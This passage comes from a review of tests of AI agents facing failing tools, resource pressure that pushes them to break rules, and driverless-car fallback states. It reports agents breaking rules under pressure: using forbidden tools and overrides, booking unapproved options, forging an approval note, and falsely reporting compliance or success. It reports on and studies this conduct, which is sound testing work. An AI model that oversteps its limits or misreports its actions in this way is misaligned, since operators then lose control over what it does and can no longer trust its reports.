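| **Timeout** | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| **Renamed parameter** | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| **Missing tool** | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| **Corrupted value** | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The paper attributes this to retries being unable to restore a lost tool, but it also describes the faults as occurring once, with later calls working normally. If the tool did come back, the agents may have stopped trying it too early.

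Agents noticed far fewer corrupted values than timeouts but recovered just as often. This recovery rate is less reassuring than it looks, because scores based on the end state miss cases where the agent gives the user wrong information. For example, an agent that reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user hasn't changed the account, so the end state is still correct. To find this kind of failure, the tester has to compare the agent's final message with the true values.

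Overall, agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed the fault (55.6% of runs) or not (55.7%). This comparison is distorted because corrupted values were the hardest faults to notice but among the easiest to recover from. For the same type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but this link was no longer statistically significant after the analysis also accounted for differences between models.

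### Faults that persist

Each fault in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* occurred once, while Iannillo and colleagues mostly used faults that last until somebody repairs them. Their experiment targets the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool requests and replies that isn't tied to one company. The agent contains an MCP client, and each MCP server offers one or more tools. Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between the two, acting as a server to the agent and as a client to the real server, so the tester doesn't have to change the agent or the server.

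The injected faults are based on public issue reports and discussions of code changes from 1,774 MCP projects. After filtering, 57,240 threads remained, and GPT-4o sorted them by type of failure and how long it lasted. Of these, 42,411 didn't describe a failure and others were unclear, so the mix of faults comes from 13,824 threads.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
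| **Explicit error** | An error message | 71.2% |
| **Incorrect output** | The result with some words replaced | 13.7% |
| **Silent drop** | Nothing, ever | 8.2% |
| **Invalid output** | The wrong type of data, such as a number in place of text | 4.0% |
| **Delayed response** | The result after 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| **Minor mistake** | The result with some characters replaced | 1.4% |

The agents used two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and three frameworks (the software that runs the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls). Every combination ran without the injector, with the injector idle and with faults:

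25 tasks × 3 repeats × 3 frameworks × 2 models × 3 conditions = 1,350 runs

Faults cut the average task score, as graded by a language model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But 88% to 97% of the runs with faults still finished without a crash or a timeout, compared with 95% to 100% of runs with the injector idle. An operator who monitored only completion would therefore see a small dip while scores fell by 60%. Scores fell less when the model could do without the tool. The drop was 19% on a unit conversion task, which a model can often work out itself, and 97% on a task that needed live data about video games.

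The two experiments' results seem to conflict on how much tool faults matter, probably mostly because the faults lasted for different lengths of time. About 91% of the faults in MCP-Injector's mix were permanent, so an agent that tried again usually got the same bad result. The experiments also measured different things, since a judge that scores answers will penalise wrong information that a check of the end state would miss. Because public reports over-represent lasting faults, Iannillo and colleagues treat their mix as a stress profile, not as an estimate of how often tools fail in operation. Their 60% figure therefore applies to lasting tool failures rather than intermittent connection problems.

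### Do larger models cope better?

The 120-billion-weight model showed no more tolerance of faults than the 20-billion one. It kept a share of its fault-free score that was 0.9 points lower, but the 95% interval runs from 39 points lower to 37 points higher, so either model could be much more tolerant. The larger model also finished slightly fewer of the runs with faults, 91.1% against 95.6%, but about half of that gap was also present without faults, and the rest may be chance.

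Iannillo and colleagues list other possible reasons for the larger model's results. It encountered more faults per run, an average of 4.6 compared with 3.9, and wrote longer outputs within the same 16,000-token limit. They also note that both models came from the same family and ran on the same setup, so the result may not apply to other model families or setups.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, compared six open models on a test called ToolMaze. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in fault-free success but only 4.9 points in the rate of recovery from faults. The models come from different companies and differ in much more than size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. But it suggests that operators can't infer a model's fault tolerance from its ordinary test scores.

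### When there is another way to finish

ToolMaze consists of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Zhu and colleagues worked out in advance every valid way to complete each task, so they know whether an alternative exists when a tool fails. A quarter of the tasks have no alternative, so the right response to a permanent failure is to stop. Each fault is either explicit or silent, and either brief or permanent. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the strongest models completed, with and without a prompt warning them that tools may fail and suggesting ways to recover.

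| Model | No fault | Explicit, brief | Explicit, permanent | Silent, brief | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | – | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | – | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Without the warning, a single wrong value cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's success from 77.0% to 5.8%, a retention of 7%, even though asking the tool again would have produced the right value. ToolMaze's tasks feed one tool's output into the next, so an agent that accepts a wrong value is likely to get all the later steps wrong.

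The warning helped a lot here, whereas the instruction in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* to check each result did not. The warning may have helped more because it told agents what to do about a fault as well as to look for one. The models also differed, and the wrong values may have been easier to spot here. But Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with faults, so their results don't show whether it also makes agents distrust tools that work. An operator who adds such a warning should also test it on fault-free tasks and count false alarms and unnecessary retries.

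*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made the alternatives harder to find by having agents search a library of 1,665 retail tools to complete 327 tasks. The test then replaced some of the tools on the valid routes with ones that returned errors or nonsense, or did something slightly different. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks with no replacements, around 30% when one working route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one.

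Replacements that silently returned nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna", harmed performance most. Agents were also more likely to pass these values to the next tool than values from other replacements. In failed runs with replaced tools, 71% of the calls that made no progress came after the agent had already found a useful tool, so searching was often not the problem. Liu and colleagues also told agents to continue whenever they were about to stop with a wrong answer, up to five times, but most models gained less than 5 points. Agents in real use wouldn't get this hint, because nobody would know yet that their answers were wrong.

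### Timeouts and rate limits

Brief explicit faults are easier to handle, because agents can usually wait and try again. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on simple scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks. Agents completed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts and 75 of 80 in which tools limited the rate of requests. That difference could easily be chance, but Gupta also saw agents abandon tasks after a rate limit when they could have waited. This fits Sigdel and Baral's finding that their rule-based agents failed all such tasks.

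Gupta also compared ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, with Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reflects on its failures. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler designs are more robust, but the difference could be due to chance. The main drop in success that the paper reports, from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from tool faults.

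An agent can recover from more tool failures without completing more tasks. Sigdel and Baral's simplest agent recovered from none of its timeouts. Adding rules for repairing failed calls raised the recovery rate to 50%, but both versions completed half of the tasks that had timeouts. The agents with repair rules also violated policies more often when the tools' interface changed. Testers should therefore report completed tasks and policy violations alongside any recovery rate.

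The four tests suit different purposes:

| Test | Tasks | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench (Gupta) | 20 | Combining tool faults with reworded requests |
| ToolMisuseBench (Sigdel and Baral) | 6,800 | Replaying exactly the same faults after each change to an agent |
| ToolMaze (Zhu and colleagues) | 400 | Comparing explicit and silent faults when the valid alternatives are known |
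| PlanBench-XL (Liu and colleagues) | 327 | Agents that must search a large set of tools |

### Training a model to recover

Developers usually train agents on examples in which the tools work. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted failures into such examples and had GPT-5 write the recovery steps. They trained four small models on more than 50,000 of these modified examples. When a tool fails during use, the agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the recovery steps recorded for it.

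| Model | Untrained | Trained, without the look-up | Trained, with the look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

The figures are the share of failures from which the agent recovered. Training seems to account for more than half of the gain in three models and slightly less than half in Llama. The look-up seems to account for the rest. The agents also reported their results more honestly. Gemma falsely claimed success after 71% of failures before training, and after 17% with both training and the look-up. With both, it needed about 3.2 steps per task instead of 2.1.

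These results probably overstate what training would achieve in a real service. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the recovery steps and graded the agents, so part of the improvement may come from learning to respond as GPT-5 would. The paper also reports some figures inconsistently, such as Gemma's task success, which is 78.4% in a table and 87.4% in the text. The look-up compares error signatures, so it is unlikely to help much when a tool returns a plausible but wrong value.

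### When a retry acts twice

Retrying a failed request is safe when the agent is only reading information, but not when it is moving money. Suppose the shoe shop's agent asks the payment service to refund €80. The service pays, but its reply gets lost, and the agent sees a timeout. It would see the same timeout if the request had never arrived, so it can't tell whether a retry would refund the customer twice.

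Suppose also that the shop issues 1,000 refunds of €80 a day. 20 of them time out, but the service had already paid 10 of those. If the agent retries every timeout, 10 customers get their money twice and the shop loses €800. If it assumes that every refund went through, 10 customers get nothing. If it stops, the shop doesn't know which of the 20 customers got their money.

The usual remedy is to make the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The shop already gives each refund a unique number. If its software reuses a refund's number whenever it retries that refund, the payment service pays the 10 missing refunds and ignores the 10 repeats. This works only if the service checks the numbers.

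In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (November 2026), Xu tested how much protection this gives by replaying 96 recorded model outputs through several versions of an agent's surrounding software and interrupting the process at chosen moments. The agent's actions were adding an alert, updating a ticket and moving a case from one state to another. A separate log recorded what actually happened. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, each of the three simpler versions carried out the same action more than once in 117 trials. The full version, which recorded each action before starting it and gave it a fixed identifier, never did.

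Xu then switched off only the step in which the software, after a crash, checks the target system to see whether its action took place. The software still never repeated an action, but in all 100 trials in which it crashed just after acting, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. In the refund example, the shop wouldn't refund any customer twice, but it wouldn't know which customers it had refunded. It needs both the unique number, to prevent a second refund, and a look-up of that number, to find out whether the first went through.

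In a further experiment, replies got lost or arrived late. Over 100 trials, the simpler versions duplicated all 66 alerts and ticket updates but none of the 34 changes to a case. The target accepted a case change only if the case was still in the expected state, so it rejected the second attempt. A shop can use this simpler safeguard by letting its software pay a refund only if the order's status is still "refund due".

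The full protection handled only 3 actions a second on a Windows computer, compared with about 21 for the simplest version. This wouldn't matter for a shop that gets 600 requests an hour, or one every six seconds, but it could for a larger business. The full version also marked an action as complete only if there was a saved record of it, so when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The study used only 24 constructed cases and a target system that Xu also built, so the pattern of failures is more informative than the exact rates.

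Agents create two further risks that don't show up in a recorded output. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type of fault, but they nearly always changed the arguments. If the shop's software derives the unique number from the contents of the request, a retry with a slightly different reason for the refund looks like a new refund. The number should depend on the order and the item, and the model shouldn't be able to change it. An agent may also switch tools after a timeout, for instance by sending a voucher when the card refund actually went through. The payment service can't detect that, so a single record has to cover every way of compensating the customer.

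To test whether an agent repeats actions, the tester must let the tool act and then discard its reply. Many fault injectors instead block the request before it reaches the tool, as MCP-Injector does in a silent drop, so even a careless agent's retry can't repeat the action. The tester should also check the records of the service that acted, for example by counting payments in a payment service's records, since the agent's report may be wrong.

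### Does the software around the model matter more than the model?

Iannillo and colleagues suggest that how a framework handles errors matters more than the size of the model. Under faults, agents using the LangChain framework lost 4.3 points out of 10, and agents using the other two frameworks lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more. One of these differences is barely statistically significant and the other is not, even without correcting for testing both, so Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Agents using the framework with the largest loss called more tools, so they encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain agents. They may have lost more points because they faced more faults, not because the framework handled errors worse.

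Experiments that keep the model the same and change only the software give clearer evidence. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) added a program that checks every tool result against rules learned from normal runs, for instance that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program attaches a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use, but it doesn't block anything. On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults, adding the program raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%.

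The gain disappeared when Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of tools from the note, so a warning alone was not enough. This fits the finding in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that noticing a failure was only weakly linked to recovering from it. It may also explain why ToolMaze's prompt, which suggested ways to recover, worked better than a plain request to check. The rules caught about 80% of the silent faults on these tasks and wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal results. But when the faults imitated real incidents, including the kind Wu collected from his personal assistant, the rules caught only 46% of those they hadn't been built for, and completion didn't improve.

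*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes software that matches its response to the type of failure. The software waits and retries after a timeout, repairs malformed requests and fetches a new copy of outdated information. It completed 98.8% of runs on 100 simulated tasks, compared with 94.5% for software that only retries. When each task allowed only one recovery attempt, the rates were 94.0% and 85.3%, a wider gap. Most of these runs were simulations without a live model, so they show that a targeted response can work better than retrying alone, but not how much a real agent would gain.

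The choice of model matters too. In ToolMaze, where every model had the same tools and the same warning, MiniMax-M2.7 completed 22% of the tasks with faults and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%. Training raised Gemma's recovery rate by 38 points before the look-up added another 28. The evidence therefore shows that better software can help a lot without a change of model, but it doesn't show that software matters more than the model. Testing that would require an experiment with several families of models and several frameworks, in which every agent meets the same number of faults.

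Software checks have a practical advantage for an operator, whether the software or the model matters more. A rule that rejects negative prices works the same way after a shop changes its model, but the shop has to measure again how often the new model questions odd results.

### How far the results apply to newer models

Both October 2026 experiments used small or older models, so their detection and recovery rates may not hold for the best current ones. The strongest models in these studies are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all tested in ToolMaze (June 2026). GPT-5.5 completed 70% of tasks when there were no faults and an average of 31% when there were, or 44% with the warning. These models were much better than the small ones at ordinary tool use, but still far from reliable when a tool failed.

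Newer models may do better, and ToolMaze's tasks and code are public, so an operator can run them on the model it plans to use. A smaller test on the operator's own tasks can show whether the main weakness remains. The shoe shop could run its agent 100 times with no fault, 100 times with an error message and 100 times with a wrong value that contradicts something else the agent has seen, without repeating a task within a set. With 100 runs per set, the 95% margin of error for each result is at most about 10 points either way. This is enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 91% and 59%, but detecting a gap of 5 points would take many more runs.

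## Testing whether agents break rules when resources run short

An agent can also fail without losing any ability. Suppose a company's AI agent books hotels for staff and may use only company-approved hotels. The only approved hotel with vacancies costs more than the budget. The agent can still read and follow the rule, but it can't complete the task if it does. If it books an unapproved hotel instead, letting it reason longer may not help, because it didn't misunderstand anything.

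The correct response is to report that no booking fits the rules, explain why, and leave the decision to someone authorized to change the rule or the budget.

### How the tests create a conflict

These tests give an agent a goal and a fixed rule, then tighten a limit on time, money or access until the agent can't reach the goal without breaking the rule. A failed tool can have the same effect if it was the only permitted way to finish. The agent also needs a working way to break the rule, since otherwise an obedient agent would look the same as one that had no choice.

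In the hotel example, two nights at the approved hotel cost €240, and an unapproved website offers a room for €140. The tester tries budgets of €300, €250, €200 and €150. Only the first two let the agent book a room without breaking a rule. If the agent uses the unapproved website even with €300, the shortage isn't the cause. If it refuses to book anything with €300, its refusal with €200 is weak evidence that it respects the rule.

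In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) had a language model read agents' reasoning and rate from 0 to 5 how far the agents justified breaking a rule to themselves. The table applies that scale to possible responses from an agent with a €200 budget.

| Response | Hotel booked | Rules kept | Accurate report | Rationalisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the only approved hotel costs €240, and asks whether to raise the budget or change the dates | Yes, if someone agrees | Yes | Yes | 0 |
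| Notes that the trip is urgent, but keeps to the rule and reports the problem | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Forgets the rule and books the unapproved room | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Looks for a loophole, finds none and reports the problem | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Books the unapproved room and apologises | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Books the unapproved room, arguing that the meeting matters more than the rule | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
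| Does the same, but reports that the hotel is approved | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Books the approved hotel for €240 without asking, and explains the extra cost | Yes | No | Yes | 4 or 5 |

The score describes the agent's reasoning, so it can't replace a record of what the agent did. An agent that looked for a loophole but kept the rule gets a 3, while one that forgot the rule and broke it gets a 2. The score also doesn't separate an agent that admits a violation from one that hides it. A tester should therefore record all four columns.

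### Targets that rise out of reach

The clearest evidence that an unreachable target leads to violations comes from *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026). Eight models made simulated business decisions over 30 rounds, and the performance target rose every ten rounds. In a matched control, the target stayed at its initial level.

In one scenario, the agent managed investments and had to keep a risky holding below a fixed limit while pursuing a target return. In another, it set wages, for which the legal minimum was 2,320 yuan, but the cost target had fallen to 2,200 yuan by the last ten rounds. No model broke either rule in the control. The table shows how often five of the models broke them when the target changed.

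| Model | Investments, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 | Wages, rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 90% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| **Average of all eight** | 0% | 88% | 84% | 44% |

Tests of single decisions would not have predicted this, because GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke rules in only 0.3% of their actions in separate investment cases without memory. Asking agents to break the rule would also have missed the problem, since none of the eight models complied when a user explicitly asked for a holding above the limit. But when the agent had only a return target for the same decision, two models exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their actions.

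The violations appeared suddenly, probably because the target rose in large steps. An operator who waits for a gradual increase in violations could notice the change only after it has happened. A tester should try several targets close to the point where the goal starts to conflict with the rule.

These percentages exclude every round in which the agent took no action. If an agent declined to act nine times and broke the rule once, its violation rate would be 100%. Ling and colleagues report inaction separately because it can mean either that the agent held back from breaking the rule or that it failed to do its job. To tell the two apart, a test needs to give the agent an explicit option to report that it can't meet the target.

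### Urgent messages and blocked routes

Jiang and Tang sort pressure into three types: resource scarcity (too little time or money, or too few steps), environmental friction (failed tools, missing information and rigid rules) and social inducement (urgent or emotional users and tempting shortcuts). In each of their 1,000 tasks, a strict rule conflicted with the user's goal. The tasks were drawn from travel planning, web browsing, general tool use and medicine, and each had a low-pressure and a high-pressure version. The main results combine the three types of pressure.

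| Model | Rule checks passed, low → high pressure | Goal success, low → high pressure | Rationalisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% → 32.2% | 13.1% → 9.2% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% → 32.8% | 12.2% → 11.6% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% → 39.7% | 48.1% → 50.0% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% → 46.8% | 66.3% → 58.5% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% → 54.5% | 60.9% → 69.0% | 4.6 |

Under higher pressure, GPT-4o kept 77% of its rule-following, while its goal success rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. But their measure of success includes both goals reached by breaking a rule and justified refusals of impossible tasks. In the hotel example, booking the unapproved room and reporting the problem would both count as success. The rise therefore doesn't show how much breaking rules helped GPT-4o reach its goals. GPT-4o also failed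 29% of the checks under low pressure, so pressure explains only part of its failures.

The paper's claim that better reasoning speeds up the decline is weak too. Llama-3-70B had the third-highest rationalisation score but the smallest drop in rule-following. Having models review their own plans first increased GPT-4o's drop from 16.6 to 18.0 points but reduced Qwen3-32B's from 13.0 to 12.2, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

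Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, present the same table of results, so their paper doesn't count as a second experiment. It adds a formula, which in simplified form is

pressure = (work still needed ÷ resources left) × social urgency

If an agent needs six more tool calls and has 12 left, the ratio of calls needed to calls left is 0.5. With three left, the ratio is 2, and an urgent message that doubles the pressure brings it to 4. In this model, the agent breaks a rule once the pressure exceeds a fixed penalty for violations. This assumes the agent is certain to fail if it keeps the rule and certain to succeed if it breaks it. If breaking the rule works only half the time, the pressure must exceed twice the penalty.

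Jiang and colleagues describe the formula as conceptual and not meant for calculation. Their conclusion that violations are "mathematically optimal" follows from their assumptions, which count an honest refusal as a failure. The formula is still useful for designing a test because it predicts that scarcity and urgency multiply each other's effects, which a tester can check by varying the two separately.

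*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) found that older models also gave in to escalating messages. It tested 12 models in 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, dangerous biology and chemistry, and AI systems that copy themselves. In each scenario, the agent has a permitted tool that always returns an error and a forbidden one that works. Its instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would do. The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. The six kinds of pressure include time, money and computing resources. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour.

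On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 3.6% and 3.7%, so a test without pressure would have made them look equally safe, but they ended at 12.2% and 77.8%. When asked directly, models acknowledged in more than 99% of scenarios that they weren't allowed to use the tool, so they hadn't misunderstood the rule.

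Part of the increase may come from the length of the test. The agent gets up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 156 in all. If it gives up, the software still sends the next message. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the pressure levels and still used the forbidden tool in 46.1% of scenarios. An agent that correctly gives up 12 times and breaks the rule on the last attempt counts the same as one that breaks it at once. Sehwag and colleagues report how early each model broke the rule, which helps, but a control with 12 neutral messages would show how much of the increase comes from repetition.

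### Instructions to keep going

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control. It kept the shortage the same and varied how hard the software pushed the agent to finish. Its 97 scenarios take place in seven simulated organisations. The agent usually lacks access or authority. For example, a payment may need a second signature when the person who could sign is away. Every way to reach the full goal breaks a rule, so the agent has to stop and report.

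Each task ran with and without "persistence". In the persistence runs, the agent was told at the start to see the task through, and when it stopped, it received a message sending it back to work, up to six times. Persistence raised the average violation rate of 12 open models from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.5%.

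Some agents mostly kept the rules even under this pressure. With persistence, six models broke the document rules in 72% to 90% of runs, and the other six did so in 1% to 14%. GLM 5.3, which had the lowest rate, took the same action in 94% of runs in which no rule forbade it, so it wasn't just refusing to act. These results are evidence against Jiang and Tang's claim that such violations become inevitable as agents take on longer and more complex work.

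To separate the effect of the instruction to continue from that of the extra turns, Lee and colleagues also ran tasks in which the software sent only a notice that the message was automated. Violations differed significantly from those in the runs without persistence in only one of 24 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. Each comparison had only 97 pairs of runs, so it could have missed a small effect. But half of the violations that occurred only with persistence came before the software had sent any message, so the instructions at the start were enough to produce them.

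In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent started using the work tools. A language model examined 178 violations that happened only with persistence. In 89% of those that involved a document rule, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

But an agent that knows a rule can still break it by accident. In 37 of the 178 cases, the agent ran the forbidden action as a test or by mistake. In another 29, it misidentified the protected item or included it in a bulk command. More than a third of the cases may have been errors, which better checks would do more to prevent than reducing the pressure on the agent.

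The agents' reports were unreliable. Agents disclosed the violation in only 67 of the 178 cases, and in 60 they falsely reported that they had followed the rule. The testers found the undisclosed violations by checking the tools' logs.

### Does the shortage cause the violation, or does the wording?

Most of this pressure is text. In PropensityBench, for example, the messages describe budgets and time running short, but the agent doesn't run out of either. An agent could also take such messages as permission to break the rule, such as when a board member writes that the company will collapse without a result.

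One pair of cases from Jiang and Tang suggests that the wording of a request can affect whether an agent breaks a rule. The agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 am without using a plane, but the fastest train arrived five hours late. When the request stressed urgency, the agent booked a flight "as an exception". When it didn't, the agent found the same problem and refused. The shortage was identical in both cases, so it can't have been the whole cause, though a single pair doesn't show how common this is.

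The rising targets are similarly ambiguous. Ling and colleagues' control rules out task difficulty as the cause, since the agents followed the rules whenever the target was reachable. But an employer who sets a wage target below the legal minimum may seem to be ordering an illegal wage. A tester could check this by keeping the target fixed and making the legal options more expensive.

The hotel test can separate the two causes by combining two budgets with two wordings. Suppose 100 different trips in each condition give these invented violation rates:

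| Budget | "Please book a hotel for this trip." | "This trip is critical. Don't come back without a booking." |
|---|---|---|
| €300 | 2% | 4% |
| €200 | 8% | 38% |

The shortage alone adds 6 points and the urgent wording alone adds 2, but together they add 36. The remaining 28 points come from the combination, as the pressure formula predicts. A third wording could state that the trip is critical but that the agent should report back if nothing fits. If violations fell to about 8%, the ban on returning without a booking would be the cause of the extra violations, since the trip is equally important under both wordings.

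A forbidden tool's name can affect how often agents use it. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but left the warnings about them unchanged, average use rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and use by OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Testers should use the real tools' names.

### Does the agent recognise a test?

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would at work, so the test would understate the risk. It could also treat the situation as a game in which nobody gets hurt, in which case the test would overstate the risk. PropensityBench may look artificial because its permitted tools never work and it uses 12 escalating messages. Unfinished-Bench has a more realistic setting, with 1,301 listed employees and 8,066 chat messages, but agents may still suspect that the work isn't real.

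The main results of these experiments combine runs in which the agent suspected a test with runs in which it didn't. PropensityBench has a type of pressure called "evaluation awareness", but it tells the agent that few people review its actions, which doesn't test the effect of suspecting a test. A tester can search the agent's reasoning for remarks that the situation looks staged and compare violation rates in runs with and without them. An agent may suspect a test without writing it down, so the tester should also run a version with more realistic details and see whether the violation rate changes.

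### Would a competent person do the same?

A sensible employee would commit some of these violations. Many would book the approved hotel for €240 and explain the extra €40. In one of Jiang and Tang's medical scenarios, the agent overrides a lock to save the life of a patient who is getting worse in an isolated place. They present this as a failure, but many doctors might do the same.

The experiments don't compare agents with people who face the same choices. PropensityBench's 54 human reviewers only judged whether the scenarios were realistic and coherent. For a proper comparison, the tester would give qualified people the same information, tools and deadlines as the agents, and have other experts decide beforehand which responses are acceptable. Both groups would also need the same ways to get help. In Unfinished-Bench, the agent can't contact the absent approver, whereas an employee would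 normally phone someone.

If the people also break the rule, the operator may need to rewrite it to allow for emergencies. That doesn't excuse an agent that breaks the current rule and hides it.

### Reducing the violations

Jiang and Tang tried four remedies. One repeated the rules prominently in the instructions, and another had the agent review its plan before acting. The third, pressure isolation, used one model call to remove urgent language and condense tool errors, and a second call to plan from the cleaned-up summary. In the fourth, a separate verifier checked the plan against the rules before the agent acted, but this brought an improvement of only 3.2% in preliminary tests. The table shows the share of rule checks passed under high pressure with the first three.

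| Model | No remedy | Repeated rules | Review of own plan | Pressure isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 51.1% | 52.9% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.8% | – | – | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8% | 40.9% | 33.4% | 35.4% |

Isolation helped Gemini most and GPT-4o very little. For Qwen3-32B, repeating the rules worked better than isolation. Isolation cut that model's drop in rule-following under pressure from 13.0 points to 4.7, but 5.7 points of that 8.3-point reduction came from worse rule-following under low pressure.

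The Unfinished-Bench results suggest the easier step of putting important rules in the request as well as in a handbook. With persistence, agents broke rules stated by the user about a fifth as often as rules stated in a document. This may be partly because the agent learns that the user knows about the rule and wants it kept. Operators can also check whether a target is reachable within the rules before assigning it, and tell the agent that an honest report of failure is acceptable.

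None of this guarantees compliance, so software outside the model should block the most harmful actions. The hotel-booking tool could reject every unapproved supplier. It shouldn't offer the agent an emergency override, since the most common type of violation in Lee and colleagues' sample was using one after the normal route was blocked (52 of 178). The tool also has to verify approvals itself. In one run, an agent added a false note that the finance chief had approved a regulatory filing by email, then used an override to submit it.

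## Testing loss of sensors, power and communications in driverless vehicles

The agents in those tests could stop at any point and report that they couldn't finish, but a driverless car that loses a sensor at 50 km/h has to keep driving until it reaches somewhere it can stop. Engineers and regulators have therefore worked out in detail how a vehicle should fall back. Two incidents in San Francisco show how such plans can go wrong.

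### Operating limits and the minimal risk condition

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a document from the engineering association SAE International. It uses the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions a vehicle is designed to drive in. A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped part of one city, at up to 80 km/h, except in heavy snow. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers have to show that the vehicle drives safely within these conditions and notices when they no longer hold. It must then hand control to a person or reach a minimal risk condition.

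J3016, as quoted in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), defines a minimal risk condition as one to which a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to lower the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't complete its trip. Reaching that condition is the fallback, which Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* stresses is a separate function from driving. A Level 3 system can do all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD) but may need a person to take over when something fails, while a Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Good results in ordinary driving therefore don't show that the fallback works.

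The definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't specify how low the risk has to be. The 2022 version in *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, requires a "stable, stopped condition", which a car in the middle of a junction could meet. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to J3016. He thinks a system that only pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in Level 3. The name may also change to "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists that term in a proposed amendment to new UN rules.

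The robotaxi company Cruise divided its fallback into five degraded states, which it included in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| **DS1** | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Finishes its shift |
| **DS2** | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then returns for repair |
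| **DS3** | A fault that puts its ability to drive or fall back at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| **DS4** | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows to a stop using the backup system, away from junctions and other high-risk areas |
| **DS5** | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The car degrades gracefully, accepting a worse stopping place only when it can no longer reach a better one. All five states describe faults in the car, so none covers a working car that has misunderstood what is happening around it.

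### What the vehicle rules require

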